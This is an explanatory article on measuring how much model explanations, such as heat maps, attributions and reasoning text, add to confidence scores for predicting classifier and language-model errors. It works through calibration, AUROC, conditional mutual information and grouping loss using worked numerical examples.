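# Measuring how much explanations predict model errors beyond confidence scores

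## Errors, confidence scores and explanations

Error prediction, also called misclassification detection, means estimating whether a particular output of a machine-learning model is wrong. Most classifiers (models that sort inputs into categories) already supply a number for this purpose, the confidence score. Many systems also supply an explanation, such as a map of the most important parts of an image, a few similar past cases, or a passage of reasoning. People who check a model's work tend to look at both, but it is less clear whether the explanation helps them find errors once they have seen the score.

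A classifier may read a chest X-ray, return "pneumonia, 80%" and colour a patch of the image. Such systems date back to at least 2017, when *CheXNet* (Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues) described a 121-layer neural network, trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays, that output a probability of pneumonia and a heat map of the areas most indicative of it. If the 80% is well calibrated, about one in five such calls is wrong, and a radiologist would like to know whether this is one of them. A patch over the shoulder, rather than over cloudy lung tissue, is a further warning only if patches fall outside the lungs more often in wrong calls than in right calls with the same score. If they fall there only when the score is about 55%, she could have got the same warning from the score alone.

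### The error indicator and the confidence score

The error indicator, Z, is 1 if the model's prediction is wrong and 0 if it is right. Some researchers reverse this coding. *Can Explanations Be Useful for Calibrating Black Box Models?* (Ye and Durrett, 2021), for example, uses 1 for correct predictions. Z is unknown when the model is used. Researchers work it out afterwards on test data with known labels, so it is only as accurate as those labels. Rajpurkar and colleagues had four radiologists label 420 test images, then scored each radiologist against the other three and against CheXNet, treating each of those four sets of labels in turn as the truth. The radiologists' average F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into one measure where 1 is perfect, was 0.387. The radiologists disagreed a great deal, so some apparent model errors on data like these reflect disagreement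 about the correct label.

The confidence score, C, is a number the system gives for how likely its prediction is to be right. In most classifiers it comes from a function called softmax. The network first computes a raw score s for each of K classes, and softmax turns these into positive numbers that add up to 1:

p_k = exp(s_k) / [exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_K)]

The model predicts the class with the largest p, and C is the value of that p. With two classes, "pneumonia" at a raw score of 1.4 and "no pneumonia" at 0, the formula gives C = 4.06 / 5.06, or 0.80. Raising the first score by one point increases C to 0.92, because the exponential magnifies small differences. CheXNet has a single output and uses a sigmoid function, which is the two-class softmax with one score fixed at zero. Language models can also have other kinds of confidence score, such as a percentage the model states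 in words or the agreement among repeated answers.

### Calibration and discrimination

A confidence score can be good in two separate ways. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, define the first, which is calibration. A score is calibrated if the share of correct predictions at each confidence level equals that level, so of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. In terms of the error indicator Z and the confidence score C, P(Z = 1 | C = c) = 1 − c for every c.

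Suppose a model is right on 80% of X-rays and gives every prediction a confidence score of 0.8. The scores are perfectly calibrated, but they can't be used to detect errors because right and wrong predictions get the same score. They lack discrimination, the tendency of wrong predictions to get lower scores than right ones. If a model instead gave 0.99 to all its correct predictions and 0.98 to all its mistakes, its scores would be badly calibrated, but a threshold between the two values would catch every error.

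Guo and colleagues found that the deep networks of 2017 were less well calibrated than older ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, a 110-layer network's average confidence was far higher than its accuracy, while a much older five-layer network's average confidence roughly matched its accuracy. Temperature scaling, a simple method that divides all the raw scores by one constant fitted on held-out data, corrected the problem on most of their datasets. In a two-class problem, this does not change the order of the predictions, so the percentages become better calibrated but the radiologist catches no more errors than before.

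The training method can also deliberately shift confidence scores away from the true probabilities. Rajpurkar and colleagues trained CheXNet with a loss that gives the rarer class more weight. If one training image in a hundred shows pneumonia, their formula makes each such image count 99 times as much as an image without it, and a network that fits this objective perfectly outputs 0.8 for an X-ray whose real chance of pneumonia is about 4%. Scores from such a model need recalibrating before they can be read as probabilities.

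### AUROC and coverage

The usual measure of discrimination is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that a randomly chosen error looks more suspicious, here by having lower confidence, than a randomly chosen correct prediction. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. Ten invented predictions, sorted by confidence, are enough to compute it by hand:

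| Confidence | Outcome | Coverage if the model answers down to this row | Share wrong among those answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | right | 10% | 0% |
| 0.95 | right | 20% | 0% |
| 0.93 | right | 30% | 0% |
| 0.90 | right | 40% | 0% |
| 0.85 | wrong | 50% | 20.0% |
| 0.80 | right | 60% | 16.7% |
| 0.75 | right | 70% | 14.3% |
| 0.70 | right | 80% | 12.5% |
| 0.60 | wrong | 90% | 22.2% |
| 0.54 | right | 100% | 20.0% |

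Two errors and eight correct predictions make 16 pairs. The error at 0.60 has lower confidence than seven of the correct predictions, and the error at 0.85 has lower confidence than four. So 11 of the 16 pairs are in the right order, which gives an AUROC of 0.69. The constant score of 0.8 from the earlier example has an AUROC of 0.5, because it ties on every pair and ties count as half.

The two right-hand columns belong to selective prediction, in which the model may decline to answer and pass the case to a person. *SelectiveNet* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2019) traces the idea to Chow in 1957. Coverage is the share of cases the model answers, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Plotting one against the other gives the risk–coverage curve, which *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) credits to El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. A user can set a maximum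 risk and look for the largest coverage that meets it, or set a minimum coverage and look for the lowest risk. In the table, a clinic that tolerates a 15% error rate can let the model answer eight of the ten cases. Risk does not always fall as the model answers fewer cases. Here, declining only the least confident case raises the risk slightly, because that prediction was correct.

Only the order of the scores matters here, so softmax scores can be useful even when they are poor probabilities, as Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) argue in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. On CIFAR-10 (photographs in ten classes), their network was wrong on about 6.5% of images. Declining to classify the least confident fifth or so brought the error rate on the rest below 1%. They also used the curve to compare two confidence scores on ImageNet, a much larger image collection. When the network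 answered only the 60% of images it was most confident about, the error rate was 10% if confidence was the largest softmax probability. It was more than 20% if confidence was based on how much the output varied when they randomly switched off parts of the network, which takes more compute.

That cheap score is the one every explanation has to improve on. Earlier researchers had thresholded it, but Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, turned it into the standard baseline for detecting errors. They took trained classifiers, split the test predictions into right and wrong, and measured how well the maximum softmax probability separated the two groups. Four of their results:

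| Test data | Predictions wrong | AUROC of the confidence score | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 1.7% | 0.97 | 86% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.0% | 0.93 | 80% |
| CIFAR-100 | 20.7% | 0.87 | 66% |
| IMDB (film reviews, positive or negative) | 11.9% | 0.82 | 74% |

In these real data, the last column suggests poor calibration, while the AUROC column shows good discrimination. The digit classifier averaged 86% confidence on its mistakes, but they nearly always had lower confidence than its correct answers.

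An AUROC of 0.97 can still mean many false alarms when errors are rare. Only about 170 of the 10,000 MNIST test digits were misclassified, so flagging even 2% of the other 9,830 would produce more false alarms than there were errors. Hendrycks and Gimpel therefore also reported the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the share of flagged predictions that are wrong. With errors as the target, it was 0.48 on MNIST, against 0.017 for random flagging. Roughly half the flags were false alarms, averaged over the range from catching few errors to catching all of them.

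These were small networks by later standards. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still lists the baseline as hard to beat, though for the related task of detecting inputs unlike the training data.

### Kinds of explanation

An attribution scores each part of the input (a word, a pixel, a column of a table) by how much it contributed to the prediction. Two methods, LIME and SHAP, recur throughout the literature. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which makes many altered copies of an input by deleting words or greying out patches and runs the model on each. It then fits a linear formula to the results, giving more weight to copies close to the original, and uses the formula's coefficients as the attributions. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed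 SHAP, which starts from the model's average output, reveals the features one at a time and credits each with the change in the expected output. The credit depends on the order in which features are revealed, so SHAP averages over all possible orders.

Both methods, and heat maps like CheXNet's, run after the model has made its prediction, so they can't change it. Wu, Li and colleagues (2024) use a stricter method in *Better Verified Explanations with Applications to Incorrectness and Out-of-Distribution Detection*. A verified explanation is a minimal set of input features that, when held constant, provably keeps the prediction the same however the other features vary within given limits. They propose the size of that set as a sign of error. The size is an example of an explanation feature, E, which is any number that researchers compute from an explanation and give to an error predictor,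 a second model that guesses Z.

A second way to explain a prediction is to show training examples that resemble the new case. For the X-ray, the system would find the training images whose internal representations in the network are closest to that of the new image, and show them with their diagnoses. If seven of the ten nearest images are labelled "no pneumonia", the prediction of pneumonia looks doubtful. This search also normally runs after the prediction and does not change it. The share of the nearest images whose labels agree with the prediction is an obvious choice for E.

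Language models can explain their answers in words, either before or after answering. A rationale is a short justification, and one requested after the answer played no part in producing it. Reasoning text, or chain of thought, comes before the answer. The model generates its answer with this text as part of its input, so a different text could have led to a different answer. The 80% on the X-ray is computed before anyone draws the heat map, but the probability a language model gives its final answer already depends on the reasoning.

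People have hoped that explanations would expose errors for as long as these methods have existed. Ribeiro and colleagues open with a doctor whose model predicts flu. LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it, and the doctor uses her own knowledge to decide whether to believe it. Another of their examples shows that an explanation can expose a bad model without picking out its wrong answers. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", "Host" and "Re". These words are irrelevant to the topic, and Ribeiro and colleagues rightly concluded that nobody should trust the model elsewhere. But 99% of the training messages containing "Posting" did belong to "Atheism", so on messages from the same source,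 a highlight on "Posting" would mostly accompany correct predictions.

### The same confidence, a different explanation

Explanations can also appear to predict errors by repeating the confidence score in another form. SHAP values do this by construction, since their sum plus the average output exactly equals the model's output for that input. An error predictor given only the SHAP values can therefore add them up and recover the score. CheXNet's heat map has much the same property. It is a weighted sum of the network's last internal maps, using the same weights that produce the pneumonia score, so its average over the image equals the raw score apart from a constant. The map's overall brightness therefore carries the same information as the 80% confidence score, unless the colours are rescaled for display.

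The remaining features, the position and shape of the patch, are also correlated with the score. Saporta, Gui and colleagues (2021), in *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, compared heat maps with outlines that radiologists had drawn around ten kinds of finding. The maps tended to overlap better with the outlines when the model was more confident, with a rank correlation of 0.285 over 2,365 cases and 0.690 for fluid around the lungs. A radiologist who distrusts badly placed patches is therefore to some extent distrusting low scores, though the study did not test whether a badly placed map predicts a wrong call.

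Comparing predictions with the same confidence score avoids this problem. Suppose ten X-rays are all marked "pneumonia, 80%" and two are wrong. The score alone gives each a one-in-five chance of error. If the heat map's patch lies off the lungs in three of the ten, and both errors are among those three, the chance of error is two in three when the patch is off the lungs and zero when it is on them. If the error rate were one in five in both groups, the heat map would add no information about errors, however sensible it looked. Conditional mutual information summarizes this comparison across all confidence levels as a single quantity, which measures how much the explanation helps predict which predictions are wrong among those with the same confidence.

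## What an explanation can add to a confidence score

Conditional mutual information starts from entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. If a prediction is wrong with probability p, the entropy of its error indicator Z is

H₂(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

This is 0 when the outcome is certain and reaches its maximum of 1 bit at p = 0.5, where guessing whether the prediction is wrong is like guessing a coin toss. H(Z|C) is the average entropy left once a reader knows the confidence score C. To get it, one works out H₂ from the actual error rate at each confidence level and weights each level by its share of the predictions. H(Z|C,E) is the same average for a reader who also knows the explanation features E. The added information is the difference between the two:

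I(E;Z|C) = H(Z|C) − H(Z|C,E)

The formula uses actual error rates, so it doesn't count correcting bad calibration as information added by an explanation. If predictions with a confidence score of 0.8 are wrong 35% of the time, H(Z|C) is already calculated using that 35% error rate.

### A worked example

Suppose a model makes 1,000 predictions with a confidence of 0.8, and 200 of them are wrong, so the score is perfectly calibrated. A program turns each explanation into a yes-or-no flag, such as whether the brightest patch of a heat map lies outside the lungs. The flag marks 250 predictions, and half of those are wrong.

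| | Predictions | Wrong | Error rate | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 20% | 0.722 |
| Flagged | 250 | 125 | 50% | 1.000 |
| Not flagged | 750 | 75 | 10% | 0.469 |

The average entropy with the flag is 0.25 × 1.000 + 0.75 × 0.469 = 0.602 bits. The flag therefore adds 0.120 bits of information, about a sixth of the original uncertainty of 0.722 bits. Uncertainty rises to 1 bit for the flagged predictions, which is possible because only the average is guaranteed not to rise.

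The flag adds 0.120 bits, out of the 0.722 that a flag marking exactly the 200 errors would add. This still helps a lot in practice. Someone with time to recheck 250 of these predictions would find about 50 errors by picking at random and 125 by rechecking the flagged ones. The flag also raises the AUROC within this group from 0.5 to 0.73.

Bits also measure the quality of forecasts. Kong (2023), in *Multistable Perception, False Consensus, and Information Complements*, notes that conditional mutual information equals the expected gain from one more signal under a logarithmic scoring rule. A forecaster who puts the risk of error at 20% for all 1,000 predictions has an average log loss of 0.722 bits. One who uses the flag to put the risk at either 50% or 10% has an average loss of 0.602 bits. Both forecasters are perfectly calibrated, so an explanation can add information even to a well-calibrated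 confidence score.

### Value alone and value given the score

The marginal quantity I(E;Z), which is how well an explanation predicts errors by itself, is easier to measure than the information the explanation adds to a confidence score. But it can be much larger or much smaller than that added information.

Suppose a calibrated model gives half its predictions a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.6, so that 25% are wrong overall. A flag that fires whenever confidence is below 0.7 marks 80% of the errors and 40% of the correct predictions. On its own, the flag has an AUROC of 0.70 and provides 0.091 bits of information about errors. But it adds no information beyond the score, because anyone who has the score can work out the flag.

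Now suppose that a different flag marks half of the predictions in each band, with these error rates:

| Confidence | Flagged | Not flagged | Whole band |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 50% | 30% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 0% | 20% | 10% |
| Both bands | 25% | 25% | 25% |

This flag can't predict errors on its own, because a quarter of predictions are wrong whether or not it fires. Combined with the confidence score, it adds 0.069 bits of information about whether a prediction is wrong. A heat map feature could behave this way. For example, a single small bright patch might sit on a clear finding when confidence is high and on a stray mark when it is low. An error predictor could easily miss such a feature. A logistic regression that gives the flag the same weight at every confidence level would set that weight to zero here.

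Kong calls signals that repeat each other substitutes and signals that are worth more together complements. In Kong's example, two people each see one number and want to predict a yes-or-no event. Knowing only that the first person's number is 2 puts the chance of the event at two in three. Knowing only that the second person's number is 1 leaves the chance at one in two, where it started. Knowing both makes the event certain, so the second number has no value alone but removes all remaining doubt once the first is known.

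Partial information decomposition splits the information two signals carry about a target into a part unique to each signal, a redundant part available from either one, and a synergistic part available only from both together. An explanation's value is its unique part plus the redundant part when it is used alone, and its unique part plus the synergistic part when the score is already known. The low-confidence flag's 0.091 bits are entirely redundant, and the other flag's 0.069 bits are entirely synergistic.

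The same distinction matters when the second signal is a person's judgement. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) reanalyses an earlier experiment in which people judged whether product reviews were positive, with help from a model and several types of explanation. The explanations varied in how informative they were on their own, but nearly all added almost no information beyond the decisions people made without them. Consistent with this, showing the explanations changed people's accuracy by at most two percentage points.

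### The input as an upper limit

An attribution is a computation on the input X and the model. The data-processing inequality, which Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, state in its usual form, implies that no computation on X can increase its mutual information with anything else. The version needed here also holds the confidence score fixed, and it follows from writing the joint information in X and E in two ways:

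I(X,E;Z|C) = I(X;Z|C) + I(E;Z|C,X)

I(X,E;Z|C) = I(E;Z|C) + I(X;Z|C,E)

The last term of the first line is zero, because whoever has the input and the model can compute the attribution. The last term of the second line cannot be negative. Hence

I(E;Z|C) ≤ I(X;Z|C)

The explanation can add at most what the full input adds to the score. In the X-ray case, any information about errors in the heat map was already in the image.

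The inequality still holds for LIME, even though LIME alters the input at random and can give a different attribution each time. As *Divergence, Entropy, Information* (2017) points out, the inequality holds whenever the processed signal is independent of the target once the original is known, and LIME's random numbers have no connection with whether the prediction is wrong. This condition fails if the explanation draws on facts about the case that X leaves out, such as a laboratory result that the classifier never received.

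Guo and colleagues prove a similar result for decisions. They consider an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely each true state of the world is for every possible input. If this decision-maker has the input and the prediction, an explanation computed from them cannot improve the expected outcome of any decision, however one values the possible outcomes.

The limit shows that an attribution's information comes from the input, so a second model reading the raw input might find the same information without any attribution. This doesn't make explanations useless. Guo and colleagues derive as a corollary that the prediction itself has no value to someone who has the full input, and the same is true of the confidence score, but nobody concludes from this that radiologists should ignore classifiers.

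### The limit for reasoning text

Reasoning text needs a separate argument, because the answer depends on it. Call the question X, the reasoning text T, the chosen answer A and the true answer Y. The model generates T and then A from the question and some random sampling. Nothing in that process has access to Y except through X, so T and A together are independent of Y given X. It follows that a reader who has the question and the chosen answer learns nothing more about Y from the text. The error indicator Z depends only on A and Y, so

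I(T;Z|X,A) = 0

Including a confidence score that the same model computes from X, T and A leaves the result at zero.

A reader who predicts errors without the explanation must still see the model's answer. Otherwise, the comparison will credit the explanation with information that the answer alone provides. Suppose the question is 17 × 24, and the model gets the right answer, 408, in 70% of its attempts. A reader who knows the right answer but sees only the question would estimate a 30% risk of error. An explanation that ends in 398 would raise that estimate to 100%, but so would the answer 398 on its own.

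In *Probe Before You Preach*, Xu and Yu (2026) prove the matching result for a model that diagnoses pupils' algebra mistakes. A pupil writes that (−2)² is −4. He may have squared the 2 and then put back the minus sign, or he may have multiplied −2 by 2. Both mistakes give −4, so a diagnosis based only on the exercise and the answer adds no information about which one he made, however long it is. Setting him (−3)² would help, because the first mistake would give −9 and the second −6.

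The result holds only if the model is fixed and its text comes only from the stated inputs and independent randomness. This condition is violated if the model has access to evidence that the reader lacks, such as the results of a web search during the reasoning or a pupil's earlier work. Running a calculation in code does not violate it, since an unlimited reader could have done the same calculation.

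The proof assumes that the reader has unlimited computing power and also knows how probable each answer is for each question. But someone who has never heard of a certain river may well learn from the reasoning text that it flows through two countries, and use that to catch a wrong answer.

An explanation adds zero information only when the reader already has the question. For a reader who has only the confidence score, reasoning text may add a great deal, because it usually restates the question and ends with the answer. An error predictor that reads this text may therefore predict errors better than the confidence score does, even if the reasoning between the question and the answer contributes nothing.

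### Limited readers

Real readers, human or machine, can't extract all the information in an input. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which carries the same information as its plain text for someone with unlimited computing power, since either can be turned into the other. Everyone else can use almost none of that information until the message is decrypted. Xu and colleagues measure usable information by replacing the ideal reader with the best predictor from a limited family, such as all linear models. By this measure, processing can create usable information, so the data-processing inequality no longer holds. *Data Checklist* (2024) applies the idea to text datasets, where a feature computed from the input adds no new information but may make the existing information easier to use.

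An attribution may help a radiologist or a small error predictor use information that they already have but can't easily extract, much as decryption makes a coded message readable. The size of this benefit depends on who or what uses the attribution, so any measured gain is specific to the explanation and error predictor tested.

A limited reader can do better with an explanation without getting new information from it, though. In another experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. LIME highlights raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points. Highlights on randomly chosen words, which cannot carry any information about the review, raised it by 7. Guo and colleagues attribute such effects to people making better use of the information they already have. The added information I(E;Z|C) would be zero for the random highlights.

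### Grouping loss

Even an unlimited reader gains from an explanation if he otherwise has only the confidence score. The score reduces an entire input to one number, so inputs with very different risks can get the same score. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) gives the example of a calibrated cancer-risk model that assigns some patients a probability of 0.6. Sixty per cent of these patients have cancer, but the group could be made up of one half who all have it and another half of whom only 20% do.

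The cost of this mixing is called the grouping loss. Building on work by Kull and Flach from 2015, Perez-Lebel and colleagues split the expected loss of a probability forecast into three parts:

expected loss = calibration loss + grouping loss + irreducible loss

The calibration loss arises when a score differs from the average outcome among cases with that score. The grouping loss arises when cases with the same score have different true probabilities. The irreducible loss comes from chance that would remain even with complete information about the input.

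The Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, makes this easy to see. For the 1,000 predictions, a forecast of 20% for every error gives a Brier score of 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. Forecasts of 50% for flagged predictions and 10% for the rest give 0.25 × 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.09 = 0.13. The improvement of 0.03 is exactly the variance of the two error rates around their average, 0.25 × 0.3² + 0.75 × 0.1². (Perez-Lebel and colleagues add up the squares over all classes, which doubles these figures when there are two.)

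The flag explains 0.03 of the grouping loss. The remaining 0.13 may be pure chance, or it may come from further groups that a better explanation would separate. With log loss instead of the Brier score, the part the flag explains equals the information it adds, 0.120 bits. The whole grouping loss is then I(X;Z|C), which the data-processing inequality makes the upper bound on the information any attribution can add.

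No one knows the true probability for each input, so the full grouping loss cannot be computed. Perez-Lebel and colleagues estimate a lower bound. They use a decision tree to split predictions with similar scores into regions, based on the network's last internal layer. Then they compare the regions' error rates on held-out data and correct for the spread that small samples and the width of the score bins would produce anyway.

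Researchers tested 15 image classifiers on ImageNet-R, a collection of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of everyday objects, and found substantial grouping loss in most of them, which recalibration did not remove. After recalibration, one network's scores matched its accuracy on average but were much too high for one group of images and too low for another. Based on looking at the images, the researchers suggest that the groups differ in how realistic the pictures are. They found little or no grouping loss on ordinary ImageNet photographs, which resemble the training data. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on topics it had not been trained on and none detected on familiar ones.

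These 2022 results cover networks of that time, and a lower bound near zero doesn't rule out groups that the tree failed to find. Still, they suggest that explanations could add the most when the data differ from the training data. *Reconfidencing LLMs from the Grouping Loss Perspective* (2024) extends the method to language models, comparing error rates between subgroups of answers that have the same confidence.

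A possible improvement in bits or Brier points may not change any decisions. Suppose a clinic accepts any prediction with at least a 40% chance of being right. In the example, it accepts all 1,000, because even the flagged ones have a 50% chance. If it requires 70%, the flagged cases go to a doctor, and the flag changes a quarter of the decisions. *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers* (2025) proves a lower bound on how much a decision-maker loses by grouping cases with the same score. The bound depends on how the variance compares with the distance between the score and the threshold. With a score of 0.8 and a variance of 0.03, it is above zero for thresholds between 0.65 and 0.8. Below 0.65, the variance alone can't show whether grouping causes a loss, although in this example the flag would still change decisions down to a threshold of 0.5.

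### Errors, labels and outputs

Several studies measure how much information explanations or reasoning provide about a target other than Z, usually the true label Y or the model's own prediction Ŷ. Explanations or reasoning may be highly informative about either target and still provide no information about errors.

A classifier's output can be informative about the label without being informative about the classifier's errors. *Specialists Outperform Generalists in Ensemble Classification* (Meyen, Göppert and colleagues, 2021) describes two calibrated classifiers that detect an eye disease that half the patients have. Each is right 70% of the time. The generalist always has a confidence of 70%, while the specialist is certain and right on 40% of the images and guesses on the rest. By the paper's formula, the specialist's output carries 0.4 bits about the disease and the generalist's carries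 0.119. The generalist's confidence never changes, so its output carries no information about which of its predictions are wrong. The specialist's confidence carries 0.281 bits about its errors, which is exactly the difference between the two classifiers' information about the disease.

An identity in a proof in *Demystifying Reasoning Dynamics with Mutual Information* (2025) shows how the two targets relate once the prediction is known. With Z for the error indicator, it reads

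H(Y|Ŷ) = H(Z|Ŷ) + H(Y|Ŷ,Z)

Uncertainty about the right label has two parts, uncertainty about whether the prediction is wrong and uncertainty about which other label is right if it is. The second part is zero with two classes, because if "pneumonia" is wrong, the right label must be "no pneumonia", but it can be positive with more classes. Suppose a model labels a photograph "dog", is wrong in 20% of such cases, and the animal is then equally likely to be a fox, a wolf or a coyote. The first part is 0.722 bits and the second is 0.317 bits. An explanation that rules out the fox and the coyote but leaves the risk of error at 20% gives 0.317 bits of information about the label and none about whether the prediction is wrong.

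This identity helps to prove a theorem about labels, which implies that a language model's error rate can be low only if its internal states carry enough information about the right answers. The theorem applies to the average over all questions and doesn't identify which answers are wrong.

Information about a model's output is even less closely related to information about its errors. *Multimodal Explanations by Predicting Counterfactuality in Videos* (2018) trains a system to describe a video in words that depend strongly on a classifier's prediction, by maximising a lower bound on the mutual information between the words and the prediction. A system that simply named the predicted class would do very well by that standard, and equally well for right and wrong predictions.

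An explanation can appear to add information about errors when it only reveals the predicted class. Suppose that half of the predictions with a confidence of 0.8 are "pneumonia" and 30% of these are wrong, while the other half are "no pneumonia" and 10% of those are wrong. A heat map that highlights something only when the prediction is "pneumonia" then adds 0.047 bits of information about errors to the confidence score, but the reader could get all of it from the prediction.

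## Which baselines the explanation must beat

The added information I(E;Z|C) depends on the confidence score C as well as on the explanation. In the earlier example, a flag added 0.120 bits to a confidence score of 0.8. Suppose this flag now marks a language model's answers whose reasoning text contains words such as "perhaps" and "wait", and that these are exactly the answers that change when the model runs again. If C already includes agreement between runs, the flag adds no information.

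### Kinds of confidence score

The largest softmax probability is the usual baseline for a classifier, but it discards most of the output. Two photographs may both get "dog, 60%", one with 39% on "wolf" and the other with the remaining 40% spread over fifty animals. An explanation that reveals the runner-up might add information to the 60%, but not to the full vector of class probabilities, which already includes the runner-up. The full vector also contains the predicted class, so a heat map that lights up only for "pneumonia" gets no false credit for revealing that class. The full vector is also the fairer baseline for SHAP, because an error predictor that receives the SHAP values for all the classes can recover the whole vector from them.

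Recalibrating the probability usually makes no difference. If each old score maps to a different new score, both carry the same information, so the explanation adds the same amount to either. If recalibration also keeps the scores in the same order, the AUROC doesn't change. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, leaves the models' stated percentages uncalibrated for this reason.

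Two common calibration methods are not one-to-one, though. Binning replaces all scores in a range, such as 0.7 to 0.8, with a single value, so an explanation can seem to add information by restoring the lost detail. When there are three or more classes, temperature scaling can change how inputs rank by their largest probability. For example, an input with raw scores of 2, 1 and −10 has a largest probability of 0.73, and one with raw scores of 2, 0 and 0 has 0.79. Dividing the raw scores by a temperature of 4 reverses the order, giving 0.55 and 0.45.

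There are more ways to score a language model's confidence, because its answer may contain several tokens (words or pieces of words). Multiplying the token probabilities penalises long answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a two-token answer scores 0.81 and a ten-token answer scores 0.35. Perplexity is based on the average log-probability, so it is the same for both answers. Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, call such measures answer-token likelihoods and compare them with two other kinds of score. For self-reported confidence, they ask the model whether its answer is correct and divide the probability of "yes" by the combined probability of "yes" and "no". For agreement, they sample ten answers and calculate the share that match the most common one.

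A probe is a small classifier, often linear, that predicts from the network's internal activations whether the answer is right. It needs access to those activations and a set of labelled answers for training. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a 2026 paper on self-distillation for reasoning models, found that a probe applied just before the answer was much better calibrated than stated confidence on factual questions.

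*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a probe with features of the reasoning text. The probe reached an AUROC of 0.81 on models of 4 and 8 billion parameters. A classifier given eleven text features, such as how often the text backtracks and how long its sentences are, reached 0.78 and 0.77. Adding the probe's score to the text features raised the AUROC, so the probe provides information that those features lack. Measuring what the explanation adds requires the reverse test, in which the text features are added to a baseline that already includes the probe. A text classifier at 0.78 would clearly beat a stated confidence percentage at 0.60, but it might still add nothing to the probe.

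### Stated confidence

For many commercial models, the only confidence score an outsider can get is a percentage the model states. Kumaran's results suggest that this is a weak baseline, at least for models that answer without reasoning. Four such models answered multiple-choice questions and rated their confidence, either on a labelled ten-step scale or from 0 to 100. The calibrated probability that each model assigned to its chosen option predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, depending on the model and the questions. The AUROC for the stated ratings was only 0.51 to 0.68.

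The ratings predicted whether the model would submit an answer better than they predicted whether the answer was correct. For the labelled scale, the AUROC was higher for submission than for correctness by a median of 0.13. Kumaran concludes that stated confidence reflects a readiness to commit to an answer more than the chance that the answer is right.

Kumaran also measured something close to added information. In regressions that used all the scores together, the option probability by itself accounted for 42–87% of the explained variation in correctness, while the stated ratings made a median unique contribution of about 2%. After Kumaran removed the part of the labelled ratings that the option probability predicted linearly, the remainder had a median AUROC of 0.49 for correctness, which is about chance. Removing the part of the option probability that the labelled ratings predicted linearly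 left an AUROC of 0.69. An explanation that improves on stated confidence in models like these may therefore only be recovering information that the option probability already gave.

The ranking is less clear in reasoning models. Kumaran had both stated confidence and option probability for seven combinations of model and test, and stated confidence predicted correctness better in four of them.

### How reasoning changes the score

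The probability a model gives its answer means something different after the model has written out its reasoning. In *Multiple Choice Questions*, Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025) gave seven language models released before 2025, including GPT-4o, more than 15,000 questions in 57 subjects. Each model answered every question twice, once directly and once after reasoning step by step. With reasoning, all seven models gave the option they chose a higher average probability, and the increase was larger when the answer was wrong.

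Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, rose in five models and fell in the two from OpenAI. Fu and colleagues then kept only the questions where a model chose the same option both times, so accuracy could not change. On those questions the error rose in all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 in Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 in GPT-4o. Recalibration could in principle correct this without changing how answers rank by confidence, so the study doesn't show how much worse confidence becomes at separating right answers from wrong ones.

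Welch and colleagues measured discrimination in newer models that read both images and text. Their prediction rejection ratio shows how well a score does when the least confident answers are dropped first. Random order gives 0 and perfect order gives 1. These are their results for Qwen3-VL-8B, an open model, on visual mathematics problems (MathVista) and on photographs of cat and dog breeds:

| Test and score | Direct answer | Prompted to reason | Version trained to reason |
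|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics: answer probability | 0.43 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Mathematics: self-reported | 0.47 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
| Mathematics: agreement | 0.35 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| Pets: answer probability | 0.71 | 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Pets: self-reported | 0.71 | 0.31 | 0.54 |
| Pets: agreement | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.22 |

In mathematics, accuracy rose from 64% to 70% with prompting and was 80% in the version trained to reason. The answer probability became almost useless for finding errors, while agreement became much better at finding them. On the pet photographs, agreement got worse at this, and reasoning did not raise accuracy.

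Welch and colleagues attribute the loss to the reasoning text determining the answer before the model gives it. In one of their examples, the model misreads a 2-inch length as 3 inches. By the end of the reasoning, "3" is the obvious next token, and its probability carries little information about the picture. They tested this explanation on 3,900 questions about images where the final answer also appeared in the reasoning text. Blanking out those mentions and rescoring the same answer raised the rejection ratio from 0.14 to 0.48, close to the 0.50 for direct answers. Blanking out the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.21. On the mathematics problems, random blanking did substantial damage, so the test is harder to interpret there.

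A weak confidence score can greatly inflate the measured gain from explanations. If the score has a rejection ratio of 0.01, almost any feature of the reasoning text that is related to error will appear to add information. When a study of a reasoning model uses only the final answer's probability as C, the measured gain mostly reflects how poor a predictor of error that probability has become.

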